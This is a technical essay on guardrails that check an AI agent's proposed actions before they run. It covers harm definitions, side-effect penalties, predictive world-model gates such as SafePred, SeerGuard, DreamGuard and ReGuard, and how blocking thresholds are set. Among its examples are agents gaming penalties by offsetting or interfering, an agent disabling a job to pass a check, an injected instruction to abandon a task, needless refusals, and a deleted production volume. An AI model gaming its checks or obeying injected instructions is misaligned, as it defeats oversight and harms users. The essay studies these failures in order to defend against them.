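Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a gate that recorded only survival would rate them equally. But the second treatment kills 20% of the patients who would have recovered without it, or 10% of all patients, while the first kills no one.

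Their definition compares the action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. For context $x$ and outcome $y$, with $U$ as the person's utility (a number for how well off the person is), the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

The sum covers the outcomes $y^*$ that the default action might have produced for this same person, weighted by probability, and counts only those in which the person would have been better off. Reversing the difference gives the benefit. The expected gain in utility over the default is always the expected benefit minus the expected harm. For the two treatments this is 0.3 minus 0 and 0.4 minus 0.1. Both equal 0.3, so survival statistics can't distinguish them.

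Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so these probabilities have to come from a causal model. Before the action, the harm is a random variable, so a gate would have to use an estimate such as its expected value. Someone also has to choose the default action, and that choice can determine whether the action taken counts as harmful. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if following the clinical guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them could never harm a patient. Yet a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to the prescribed drug is plainly worse off for taking it.

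They replace the default action with a default utility $d$, the level of well-being that serves as the standard. An action that leads to outcome $o$ harms a person if two conditions hold:

- $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the standard
- choosing this action rather than some alternative caused $o$ rather than an outcome $o'$ with $u(o') > u(o)$

"Caused" needs a careful definition. Suppose an agent deletes a database one minute before a faulty script would have deleted it anyway. A simple comparison with what would have happened without the agent finds no difference, and therefore no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that the script deleted nothing. The database would then have survived without the agent, so the agent caused the loss. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more elaborate version of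 their measure.

Whether an agent harmed someone or only failed to help depends on the default utility, the standard against which the outcome is compared. If the standard is the income a waiter expects, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent doesn't correct a customer who already believes, wrongly, that a fare is refundable. The agent did no harm if the standard is that the customer should be no worse informed than before, but it did if the standard is a correctly informed customer.

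How a harm is classified also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, an automated car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, suffers a minor injury. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have been worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

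Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly what two people disagree about. That seems right for a court, which can hear both sides after the event. But a gate needs one standard and one list of alternatives before the agent acts, so its developer has to settle the disagreement in advance or leave the case to a person.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

A developer might instead try to limit how much an agent changes, without naming any bad outcome. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure of such changes in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They subtract it from the agent's reward during training, but a gate could compare it with a threshold.

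Let $R(x;y)$ express how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and, with discounting, smaller the more steps the journey takes. The relative reachability measure compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

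This measure is the average loss of access to all possible states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a higher penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

The difficult part is choosing the baseline. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the run lasts 20 steps. Suppose the baseline is the world in which the agent never did anything, so the vase breaks. The agent could quickly reach states with a broken vase from that baseline, but from the real world it would first have to put the vase back and wait. With discounting, this delay counts as a loss of access, so the agent is penalized at every step for having saved the vase. Because it has already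 collected its 50 points and the penalty stops once the vase breaks, the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The discounted measure with this baseline scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Without discounting, the measure given above did not have this problem, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

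Using the starting state as the baseline also solves the vase problem, since the vase was whole at the start. But it fails if the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the measure penalizes the agent for that. The agent's best response is therefore to take the dish off the belt, although its task was only to walk to a goal. The researchers call this interference. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 in this case.

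Their preferred baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The person eats the sushi either way, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by stopping them. The agent is penalized at most once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The comparison has to follow both worlds forward, because a vase put on a belt doesn't break until it reaches the end. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in the vase and sushi tests and in a third test with a box that could get stuck in a corner.

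The same choice would come up in a company's database. Suppose a nightly job deletes expired customer records while an agent is working. A gate that compares the database with its starting state would count those deletions against the agent, and the agent could pass the check by disabling the job. If the agent saves a backup that was about to expire, a gate that compares the database with what it would have been had the agent done nothing would count the backup as a deviation for as long as it exists.

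Skipping the latest action isn't always a sensible comparison either. For an agent driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The method is also hard to apply in practice. The experiments took place in tiny grid worlds with a perfect simulator of inaction, and the exact measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable in anything more complex. They also suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, so somebody still has to say which outcomes matter.

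### What the measurable versions leave out

Of the four outcomes, the spending limit can be defined precisely enough to gate once someone has settled the details, and deleted production data can be if it is reworded. For the confidential document, a gate can check permissions but not what outsiders learn. "Customers misled" can't be defined precisely enough, so a gate can only check a substitute.

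| Outcome | Version that a gate can check before the change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending over a limit | Charges since midnight, before refunds, exceed the limit | Commitments to pay later |
| Production data deleted | A deletion removes a production volume with no restorable copy less than 24 hours old | Gradual corruption, and outages while someone restores the copy |
| Confidential document readable by outsiders | The access list or a sharing link admits an outside account | Copies, excerpts and hints |
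| Customers misled | A message states a price or refund term that differs from the company's database | Omissions, and true statements that give a false impression |

Replacing a vague outcome with a measurable one makes the gate look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations mislead the customer, and eight of those contain a false price or refund term. A gate that catches all eight has 100% recall for false terms but only 40% for misleading conversations, which are what people care about. Someone reading its logs would see no false terms getting through and could easily mistake that for success.

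The gap can also grow once the gate is running. When the gate blocks a message because of a wrong refund term, the agent writes another, and it can easily pass by leaving the term out. The customer may then be just as misled. A stricter substitute, such as holding every message that mentions refunds, would catch more of these cases but would also delay many correct answers.

The company can't calculate the 40% from the gate's records, which contain only the substitute. It would have to randomly sample the conversations that passed, ask those customers what they had understood, and compare their answers with the facts of the booking. That comes too late to protect the customers in the sample, but it gives an estimate of how many others the gate is missing.

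## Predicting an action's outcome with a learned world model

Once a forbidden outcome is defined, a gate still needs a prediction of whether the next action will cause it. With hand-written rules, a person makes that prediction in advance, whereas a learned world model makes it when the agent is about to act, so it can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. The model is usually a large language model that describes the expected result in words. Researchers call this kind of gate a predictive guardrail.

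### From a proposed action to a decision

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen interface. In the paper's motivating example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project's code now runs, so a check of the immediate result finds nothing wrong. But other programs depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

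Before any task begins, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules, merges duplicates and adds a general rule against straying from the user's task. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a candidate action.
2. The world model receives the candidate, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, obstruct it or do something irreversible.
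3. The same model compares the forecasts with the rules and lists those the action would break. A fixed function turns the list into a risk score $r$.
4. If $r \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set in advance, the action runs.
5. Otherwise, the model explains the risk and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one example, the user wants lines 2 to 10 of a program indented, but the screen contains an injected instruction to stop working immediately. The agent proposes to end the task as failed. The short-term forecast is that nothing on the screen will change, which gives no sign of trouble, but the long-term forecast is that the task will never be finished. The action breaks the rules against obeying injected instructions and straying from the task, so it gets a risk score of 0.8. SafePred suggests ignoring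 the instruction, selecting the lines and pressing Tab.

SafePred has the model predict the long-term result directly, without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step forecasts unreliable when pages change or an attacker may interfere.

In tests of SafePred, GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max was the world model. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, the share of runs that complied with the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and task completion rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests web agents with prompt injections, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. Guardrails usually lower completion. The increase here probably comes from SafePred's suggestions, which also help the agent out of loops and dead ends. SafePred used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took three times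 as long to run.

The evidence for long-term forecasting is weaker than these totals suggest. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risk, and the agent complied on 41 of them without any guardrail. SafePred raised that to 44, an improvement of three tasks. Removing the long-term forecast brought compliance back to about 93%, the level without a guardrail, which suggests the forecast helped. The test conditions were also favourable, because the rules came from the benchmarks' own papers.

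### Refusal, early warning and recovery

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler cycle for agents that operate phones. It first screens the user's request. Then, for each action the agent proposes, a model that reads images and text receives the screenshot, describes in words the screen that the action would produce, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent cannot revise its action.

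The main test used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Yu and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into one cost:

$$\text{cost} = 0.8 \times \text{high-risk tasks completed} + 0.2 \times \text{low-risk tasks refused},$$

with both quantities as shares. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, SeerGuard reduced this cost from 0.347 to 0.135. They also published the cost for other weights, which makes it possible to work out the two shares. The agent completed about 43% of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13% with it, while refusals of low-risk tasks rose from zero to 17%. With Gemini 3.1 as the agent, those refusals rose from zero to 26%.

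When Qwen3-VL without the special training replaced the guard, it let through 14% of the high-risk tasks and refused 29% of the low-risk ones. The training therefore stopped little additional harm but prevented many needless refusals. One synthetic training example may help explain why some needless refusals remain. The user asks for a white T-shirt, the agent taps the checkout button, and the example is labelled "unsafe" because the payment is supposedly unauthorised.

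In a separate test on 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, SeerGuard's model flagged 79.4% of the unsafe runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. The model saw each run in full, so this tested its ability to recognise harm rather than predict it.

SeerGuard's action check takes about 1.7 seconds per step, and SafePred's takes longer. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to an average of 25 milliseconds by not producing a written forecast. It represents the run so far as a fixed-length list of numbers, and a small neural network predicts how the proposed action would change them. From the predicted numbers, DreamGuard calculates one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over the run. A high danger score blocks the action, and enough accumulated risk puts it on hold.

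Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. Only the last action exposes the file, but in training the earlier ones also count as partly risky. An action $d$ steps before the first hazardous one gets the target value

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/\rho},$$

up to a maximum distance, where $\rho$ controls how fast the value falls. The step just before the hazard has a target of 1, and earlier steps have less.

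On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, and DreamGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. On AgentDojo, its false alarm rate was 29.4%.

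Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on their four benchmarks, where it flagged only 14.7 to 37.5% of the unsafe runs. These rates are hard to reconcile with SafePred's original results. The test method may explain part of the gap, because it measured only whether SafePred flagged recorded runs, not whether it could steer a live agent towards something safer. Even so, the low rates suggest that the original figures may not hold in new settings.

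Stopping is not always safe, as with the car that must steer to avoid an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guardrail, ReGuard, that can take over from the agent. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance of state $s$ from failure, negative if failure has occurred. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

which is how close to failure the system will come if it follows the best possible policy $\pi$ from now on. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure has become unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. ReGuard estimates this value for the proposed action. If a safe continuation still exists, the action runs, and if not, ReGuard substitutes its own recovery action. It learns both the estimate and the recovery actions by trial and error in a simulator.

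Their shopping test shows why the value can matter more than the next state. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. An unguarded agent began by removing items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a gate looking one step ahead would have counted each one as progress. But after the third, with two removals left, the cheapest pair the agent could end up with cost $50.99, so it could no longer meet the budget. ReGuard, starting from the same cart, finished at $40.94. It met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the unguarded agent, but GPT-4o also met it for seven without special training.

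In the larger driving test, ReGuard, working from text descriptions, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that had the car's exact position. A recovery policy trained on a language model's judgement of single actions did so in 44.4%. Pandya and colleagues also paired a good recovery policy with a separate monitor that checked only one step ahead, but this hardly improved success because the monitor often raised an alarm too late for the car to steer away.

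ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail. It also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and it has to learn a fixed definition of failure in advance. Both requirements are easier to meet for a car on a simulated road than for a company's customer database.

### Optional advice and mandatory checks

Results for a whole guardrail don't show whether the forecasts produced the gain, so Zhao and colleagues varied how much influence the forecasts had. In one setting, the agent received no forecasts. In another, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the last, a gate checked every eligible action and returned blocked ones for revision.

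They tested four acting models, each of which also served as its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, where agents handle office workflows under rules about tools, data and access. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, where a simulated robot must complete chores without creating hazards. The HarnessAudit columns below are scores from 0 to 100, and the IS-Bench columns are percentages of runs.

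| Acting model | Use of forecasts | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench completion | IS-Bench completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 77.64 | 22.98 |
| | Optional | 73.40 | 84.42 | 77.64 | 24.22 |
| | Mandatory | 85.10 | 82.41 | 77.64 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.51 | 88.07 | 96.18 | 20.38 |
| | Optional | 70.12 | 88.21 | 96.80 | 20.00 |
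| | Mandatory | 72.20 | 88.16 | 92.55 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.41 | 85.69 | 98.68 | 28.29 |
| | Optional | 62.54 | 84.22 | 96.64 | 28.86 |
| | Mandatory | 74.50 | 77.26 | 94.23 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.51 | 89.81 | 97.50 | 27.50 |
| | Optional | 75.12 | 83.31 | 95.00 | 22.00 |
| | Mandatory | 78.29 | 85.15 | 94.00 | 26.00 |

On the office tasks, the mandatory check raised safety for all four models. Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.3 points in safety and lost about one point in completion, while GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10.1 points in safety but lost 8.4 in completion. On the household tasks, Gemini completed more tasks safely with the check, and the other three models completed fewer.

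Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also tested other models as predictors, keeping Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and running a new baseline for each. The baselines use no predictions, so changing the predictor can't affect them, yet the three baselines for this agent scored 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40. A difference of two points therefore means little, and Gemini's 2.7-point gain on the office tasks is doubtful.

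The evidence that optional advice does harm looks stronger, at least for Qwen. Qwen's safety fell by 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 5.9 with Gemini's and 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. With a mandatory check, Gemini's and DeepSeek's forecasts raised its safety by only 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than its own forecasts did.

The mandatory check also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task (6.31-fold) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.15-fold). Each blocked action needs a revision, and each revision needs a new forecast, which means processing the history and rules again.

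### Inverted forecasts and real outcomes

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by changing it while keeping the mandatory check. In one condition they inverted the forecasts, so the gate treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. In another they replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives the safety score followed by the completion score on the office tasks.

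| Feedback to the gate and agent | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models scored highest on safety when the forecasts were reversed. The safety score counts violations, and an agent whose ordinary actions are blocked does too little to commit many violations. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little without its completion score.

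In a milder test, the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent wasn't using the forecast's content. That conclusion seems too strong, because the gate still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky. Blocking can therefore improve safety without a useful explanation, though explanations seem to help the agent find another way to finish the task. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

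The sandbox removes prediction error for the action being tested. Using it instead of normal forecasts raised Gemini's safety by ten points, so poor forecasts were probably limiting its safety. Qwen and GLM did not improve. Violations remained in every case because the sandbox applies only the safety checks available there and tests one action at a time, so an agent can pass the test and still break a rule a few steps later.

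### Why an accurate predictor can miss most of the danger

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, without an agent reacting to the forecasts. Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, often stayed high while recall was low. This happens whenever harmful actions are rare. If $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{recall} + (1-p)(1-\text{false alarm rate}).$$

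Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A predictor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95%. One that flags 15 of the harmful actions, along with 10 harmless ones, has an accuracy of 95.5%, but its recall is 30%.

Forecasts ran up to six steps ahead on the office tasks and three on the household tasks. For several predictors, recall dropped markedly after the first step, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was uneven, and on some household tasks recall recovered at the last step. Choosing a predictor by its accuracy can lower recall. For Qwen3.5-27B at six steps, with the full rules available, forecasting step by step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than asking for the result directly.

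The longer forecasts were harder than those a gate strictly needs. For six steps ahead, the predictor had to forecast whether the sixth action in the recording broke a rule, so it also had to guess what the agent would do in between. A forecast could therefore be wrong because it misjudged the agent rather than the environment. A live gate faces some of the same uncertainty, but it can check the sixth action when the agent proposes it.

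### How errors compound

If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets $h$ steps in a row right is

$$P(\text{all } h \text{ steps right}) = q^h.$$

If errors are independent, a world model with 97% accuracy per step has about an 86% chance of predicting five steps in a row correctly, and a 54% chance for 20 steps. A 90% chance over 20 steps would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

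Errors are often correlated. Suppose a model mispredicts one kind of server, which appears in 3% of runs, and is right about everything else. Its average accuracy per step is still 97%, but 97% of its 20-step forecasts are right at every step. The other 3% are wrong throughout, and rerunning the model won't reveal the problem because it will produce the same errors.

Forecasts can also be less accurate than the formula implies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A one-step test normally starts from the true state, but the second step of a longer forecast starts from the model's own output, which may be slightly wrong even if it was close enough to count as correct. Small errors can then push the forecast into situations unlike anything in the training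 data, where the 97% figure no longer applies.

The same paper describes how a planner that searches for good actions can end up selecting the ones whose results the model gets wrong. A guardrail that asks for revisions carries a similar risk. Suppose an agent keeps proposing harmful variants of one action, and the world model misses each with an independent probability of 10%. The chance that at least one of five variants gets through is

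$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If the variants are nearly identical, the model may catch all of them or miss all of them. The risk falls if the agent's revisions are really safer.

Many forecast errors don't matter to a gate. A forecast can get the layout of the next screen wrong and still be right that no money will leave the account. The gate also observes the real state after every action, so it can make a new forecast from there. If the harmful action is the last one and the gate can still block it, a good one-step forecast is enough. The gate needs long forecasts when the last chance to avoid harm comes earlier, as with the third item removed from the shopping cart.

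*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several ways to limit compounding prediction errors, including making shorter forecasts, accounting for uncertainty when planning, and returning often to observed data. It concludes that none of them eliminates the compounding.

### Wrong, incomplete and ignored forecasts

A predictive guardrail can fail to prevent harm because its forecast is wrong, because the forecast leaves out the relevant fact, or because the agent doesn't act on the forecast, and each fault needs a different fix.

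One of Zhao and colleagues' household runs contains a wrong forecast. The robot has to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocks the action, and the world model recommends switching the strip off. The robot tries, but the simulator doesn't allow it. When the robot proposes pouring again, the strip is still live, but the model's risk forecast is only 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring can manage the hazard. That is below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the robot pours the water and the run fails its safety check.

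A guardrail can reduce errors from wrong forecasts by relying only on those made with high confidence. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) found that more confident predictions were generally more reliable in most of its settings. The guardrail still needs another way to decide uncertain cases, and its confidence threshold determines how many false alarms it raises.

A forecast can be accurate but incomplete. At PocketOS, a world model could have correctly predicted that the request would delete one volume without showing that the volume served production. The model would need that fact in its input, because even a more capable model can't reliably infer it from the volume's identifier.

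Sometimes a model has the information it needs to recognise an unsafe outcome but hasn't learned to pick it out. It can evidently learn to predict the next screen without learning which changes are dangerous. Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL with MobileWorld, a version of it trained to predict phone screens. MobileWorld answered slightly more questions about the next screen correctly (71.4% against 70.2%), but it caught only 51.0% of unsafe runs, compared with 63.7% for the original. SeerGuard's model, which was also trained on safety examples, answered 76.2% of the screen questions correctly and caught 79.4% of unsafe runs.

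Even a correct and complete forecast has no effect if the agent never requests it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tend not to use a world model offered as a tool, and that this tendency is stronger in more capable models. When agents did use one, they often considered only one possible future or overrode the simulation with overconfident reasoning.

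Zhao and colleagues saw a similar result when advice was optional. Agents requested a forecast in 25 to 47% of the office runs and in at most 16% of the household runs, where GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one. After a forecast on an office task, agents changed the proposed action about nine times in ten. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between zero and 20%, so most of the changes had no safety benefit.

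Agents can also rely on a forecast too much. In one office run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing the report was irreversible. The world model found no personal data in the report and gave a risk of zero. The agent cited that score and filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. This may help explain how optional advice can lower safety, since a mistaken forecast of no risk can remove the agent's caution.

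A mandatory gate prevents the agent from ignoring a block, but it still lets a harmful action through if the forecast misses the harm. Developers can often tell the faults apart afterwards by comparing the forecast with the recorded outcome. If the two differ, the forecast was wrong. If they match but neither includes the harmful change, the state description needs another variable. If the forecast contained a clear warning and the action still went ahead, the fault lies in how the system used the forecast.

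### Stronger predictors

None of the seven predictors in Zhao and colleagues' study was among the strongest models available in November 2026, so stronger models might do better. SafePred's results give some support for this. On OS-Harm, it reached 99% compliance and 35% completion with Qwen3-Max as its world model, and 94% and 23% with a much smaller model trained to imitate larger ones.

Besides size, training on this kind of prediction helps. SeerGuard's model, which had that training, has only eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but it answered more of the questions about the next phone screen correctly than GPT-5.1, which got 72.7% right. People got 83.2% right.

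*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies such training on a much larger scale, using more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites, phones and desktop computers. The resulting models predict what the environment will return after an action, such as the error message from a program that runs out of memory. On the team's own benchmark, which compares predictions with real outputs, the models significantly outperformed leading general-purpose models. The benchmark does not measure how many harmful actions a gate using these predictions would catch.

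Zhao and colleagues included Qwen-AgentWorld in their tests on recorded office runs. When they asked it for the result directly, its recall stayed comparatively stable at longer horizons. They didn't use it to control a live agent, so it is unknown whether that stability would prevent more harm.

The sandbox results give a rough idea of how much a better predictor could help. Running an action in a copy of the environment is close to having a perfect one-step forecast. This raised Gemini's safety by ten points but didn't improve Qwen's or GLM's, so a better one-step predictor would probably not have helped those two. Better long-term forecasts might have helped them, but the sandbox results don't cover those.

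## Setting the blocking threshold when the world model may be wrong

Even a very good predictor gives the gate only a probability of harm, so somebody has to decide how high that probability may be before the gate blocks the action. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so even a gate with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and, on average, one of them is harmful. The gate has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. That false alarm rate is realistic: the tool-call gate Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls, and DreamGuard's lowest rate was 3.7%, though of whole runs. If $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flagged actions that are really harmful is

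$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

On an average day, the gate flags 0.9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, a precision of 0.9%. If a person spends three minutes on each, the review takes about five hours. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

Better recall barely helps, since even 100% would raise the precision only to 1%. A lower false alarm rate helps much more:

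| False alarm rate | Actions flagged per day | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 1.0 | 90% |

One person could review eleven flagged actions a day with some care, so a gate that holds actions for approval becomes usable at a false alarm rate of around 0.1%. For half of the flagged actions to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

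A gate that blocks without asking anyone can tolerate lower precision if the harm is bad enough. Let $L$ be the cost of the harm and $B$ the cost of a needless block. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{harm}) > \frac{B}{B + L}.$$

If a needless block costs $5 in delay and a lost database costs $50,000, the gate should block any action with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the database. A flagged action with a 0.9% chance of being harmful is far above that threshold. But this assumes people won't switch the gate off after a hundred needless blocks a day.

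Moving the threshold can reduce misses only by increasing false blocks, and vice versa. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for a fixed stream of proposed actions and a given miss rate, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks, which no combination of models using the same information can beat. Additional information can lower that limit. At PocketOS, looking up which environment the volume belonged to would have helped more than any adjustment of the threshold.

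A developer can also use conformal calibration to set the threshold from examples. In its standard form, the developer scores a set of known harmful actions and picks a threshold that few of them fall below. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 harmful examples. With fewer, only a threshold that blocks everything meets the guarantee. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 99 examples takes about a million recorded actions. Developers can invent examples instead, but then the guarantee depends on real harmful actions resembling the invented ones. Ray adds that blocking changes what the agent proposes next, so error rates from recorded runs may not hold once the gate is live. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed caution setting with one that adjusts while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

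### Keeping several theories of the world

The discussion so far assumes that the predicted probability is correct, but the world model behind it may be wrong. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues keep many theories of the world at once in the paper that supplied the formula for the risk of a single step.

They describe a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm works if most of them agree with the correct member, but the average can be far too low if that member is in the minority. The highest prediction is always safe to use, because the correct one can't exceed it. But for almost any action, some theory will predict disaster, so the gate should ignore theories that the evidence has made implausible.

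Each theory has a prior weight. Its posterior weight after some observations is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to those observations. The gate ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any remaining theory predicts too much harm.

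Here is how that might look for the PocketOS deletion, with invented numbers:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of a production outage |
|---|---|---|
| Only staging uses the volume | 0.90 | 0% |
| Production used the volume once and may still read from it | 0.07 | 2% |
| Production runs on the volume | 0.03 | 98% |

The weighted average is 3.1%, so a gate that limits the average to 5% would allow the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.02$, all three theories are included, the highest prediction is 98%, and the gate blocks the deletion. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the third theory is excluded, the highest prediction is 2%, and the gate allows it.

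### The bound

The guarantee, Proposition 4.5 in the paper, allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. An agent's observations always do, because its actions affect what it sees next. Provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(i^*)$, the chance is at least $1-\delta$ that the following inequality holds at every step $t$, whatever the context $x_t$:

$$\eta_{i^*}(x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}_t} \eta_i(x_t).$$

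The symbols mean the following:

- $H_t$ is 1 if harm occurs at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't
- $Z_{1:t}$ is everything observed up to step $t$
- $x_t$ is the context, such as the current state and the proposed action
- $\eta_i(x_t)$ is the probability that theory number $i$ gives to $H_t = 1$, given $x_t$ and $Z_{1:t}$
- $i^*$ is the number of the true theory
- $P(i^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory
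- $I^{\alpha}_t$ is the set of theories that pass the cutoff $\alpha$ at step $t$
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound ever fails

The left side is the real risk, which nobody knows. The right side is a number that the gate can in principle calculate.

If the true theory is in the set, the inequality holds because the maximum is at least as high as the true theory's own prediction. The proof therefore only has to show that the true theory probably stays in the set. Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. When the data come from the true theory, $W_t$ does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, because otherwise a buyer could expect to make money by selling at that point. Likewise, the true theory's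 weight has at most a chance $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior weight, so a cutoff lower than that keeps the theory in the set with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

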